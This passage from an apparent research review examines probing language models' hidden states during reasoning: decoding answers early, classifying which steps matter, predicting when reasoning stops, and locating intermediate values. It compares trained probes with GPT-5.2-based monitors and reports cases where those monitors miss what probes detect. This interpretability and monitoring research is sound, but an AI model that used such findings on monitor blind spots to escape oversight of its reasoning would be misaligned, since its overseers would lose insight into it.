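The answer can be decoded early when the model can recall or recognise it, but only late when the model has to combine several steps. The number of options doesn't explain this difference, since the earliest and latest results both come from tasks with two options. But when there are few options, early success is weaker evidence that the hidden state identifies the answer. A hidden state that only rules out two of four options raises accuracy from 25 to 50 percent without identifying the answer. For an open-ended value such as 13, ruling out half of the possible numbers would hardly raise accuracy.

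Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague impression, because on almost all tasks the answers decoded from it were less accurate than those the model gave without reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a model answering directly can do further computation that the probe can't. Still, the early results can be explained without a plan, since a model can lean towards an option without having worked out any of the steps. Kudo and colleagues likewise found that calculated values became decodable only in the equation where the model wrote them down.

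The Parity result also shows that the final answer reveals little about intermediate results. Suppose each new digit is equally likely to change whether the count is even or odd or to leave it as it is. Even if the model's hidden states held a perfect running count, which is the intermediate result here, the probe would stay at 0.5 until the last digit, because the count so far would not help predict the final answer.

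### Which steps matter and when the model stops

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, decoded whether a step was needed to reach the right answer. They used five reasoning models' free-form solutions to math problems and kept only problems that the models solved with reasoning but usually not without it. They then deleted steps as long as at least four out of five completions still gave the right answer and the remaining text stayed probable under the model. About a quarter of the steps usually remained.

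Probes trained on the hidden states distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, without access to anything after the step being classified. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the text, reached at most 60 percent. This gap exaggerates the advantage of hidden states, because the probes were trained on the task and Gemini was not. Trained text classifiers came closer but were still less accurate than the probes. Nikankin and colleagues also excluded the steps that were hardest to classify, which looked influential but turned out to be removable, and this made the task easier.

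Their selection excludes much of what makes free-form reasoning different. They cut each trace as soon as it contained enough to reach the answer, which removes later checks, and dropped steps that stated the answer. In the egg trace, such a probe might mark "16 - 7 = 9" as important and "13 to sell" as removable. A researcher could use it to decide where to look for an intermediate result, but not to decode the result itself.

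Ivanova and colleagues tested how well such methods generalize to new kinds of data. They built nine tasks on reasoning and other model outputs, and compared probes with monitors based on GPT-5.2 and with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. For the main tasks, they scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on positive examples by its accuracy on negative ones. Guessing scores 0.25, and labeling every example positive scores 0.

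One task is to predict, from part of a reasoning trace by Qwen3 32B, whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The test traces are all cut off just before the model states an answer, so they look nearly finished even when the model goes on reasoning for a long time. Probes trained on other subjects and tested on math puzzles had an AUROC above 0.90. The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than guessing, mostly because they predicted that nearly every trace would stop.

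The trained methods did better on new data than the monitors on average over the seven main tasks, though seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking. The word-count classifier and attention probes were among the best methods. Much of what probes detect in free-form reasoning can therefore be detected from the words, even when GPT-5.2 misses it. No method was best on every task, and most were close to chance at predicting whether a trace leads to an unusual answer for the model that produced it.

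Ivanova and colleagues' way of labelling could help with revised traces. A model that samples its words might continue from "Wait" in many ways, so a single continuation is a poor label for what it will do. In the stopping task, they ran the model 50 times from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 runs agreed. For the egg trace, a researcher could also run the model 50 times from just after "muffins?" and label that point with the share of runs that end with 9, instead of the value kept in one run.

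### The values themselves

These probes predict correctness, the final answer, importance or stopping, but none predicts the value of an intermediate result, such as 13, in a free-form trace.

Two other studies come closer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* decoded values, but from internal vectors instead of written text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* probed a reasoning model, but only on the numbered steps the model wrote after its free-form thinking, and it did not try to decode values.

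*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests for values that models never write, mostly when they answer directly, and shows why both successes and failures of value probes can mislead. Merin made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe identified this digit 12 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Merin then subtracted the mean hidden state of each set of ten copies from the hidden state of each copy, which removes everything the copies share. A probe trained on what was left averaged at least 79 percent accuracy in each of the four models.

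The digit was present, but differences between questions obscured it. Even with 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52 percent. So the model may represent 13 after "muffins?" even if a probe can't find it. A probe that does seem to find 13 may be doing the subtraction itself, because every word or number that Merin varied left a trace at the last token, including numbers irrelevant to the problem.

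To find out whether a model uses a value, Merin replaced only the part of the hidden state that encodes it with the same part from another problem. In one test, Qwen 2.5 7B had to name the capital of a given city's country without writing the country. Replacing the encoded country at the city's name usually changed the answer to the new country's capital. At the last token of the prompt, probes identified the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy, but replacing it there had no effect.

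Merin also tested Qwen 2.5 7B on the equations of Kudo and colleagues, having it answer without reasoning. A probe at the last token of the prompt identified the intermediate result up to 58 percent of the time. Replacing the hidden states at all five positions between the intermediate result's equation and the token before the answer produced, in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, the answer that a different intermediate result would imply. The model evidently didn't carry the value forward by itself. When the model wrote out its steps, Merin could not determine with this method whether it had computed the value early.

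This method would be even harder to apply to a model that revises itself, because the method compares prompts that differ by a single token. If the prompt is changed so that Janet eats 4 eggs instead of 3, a reasoning model may phrase its solution differently from the first sentence on, and it may never write "Wait".
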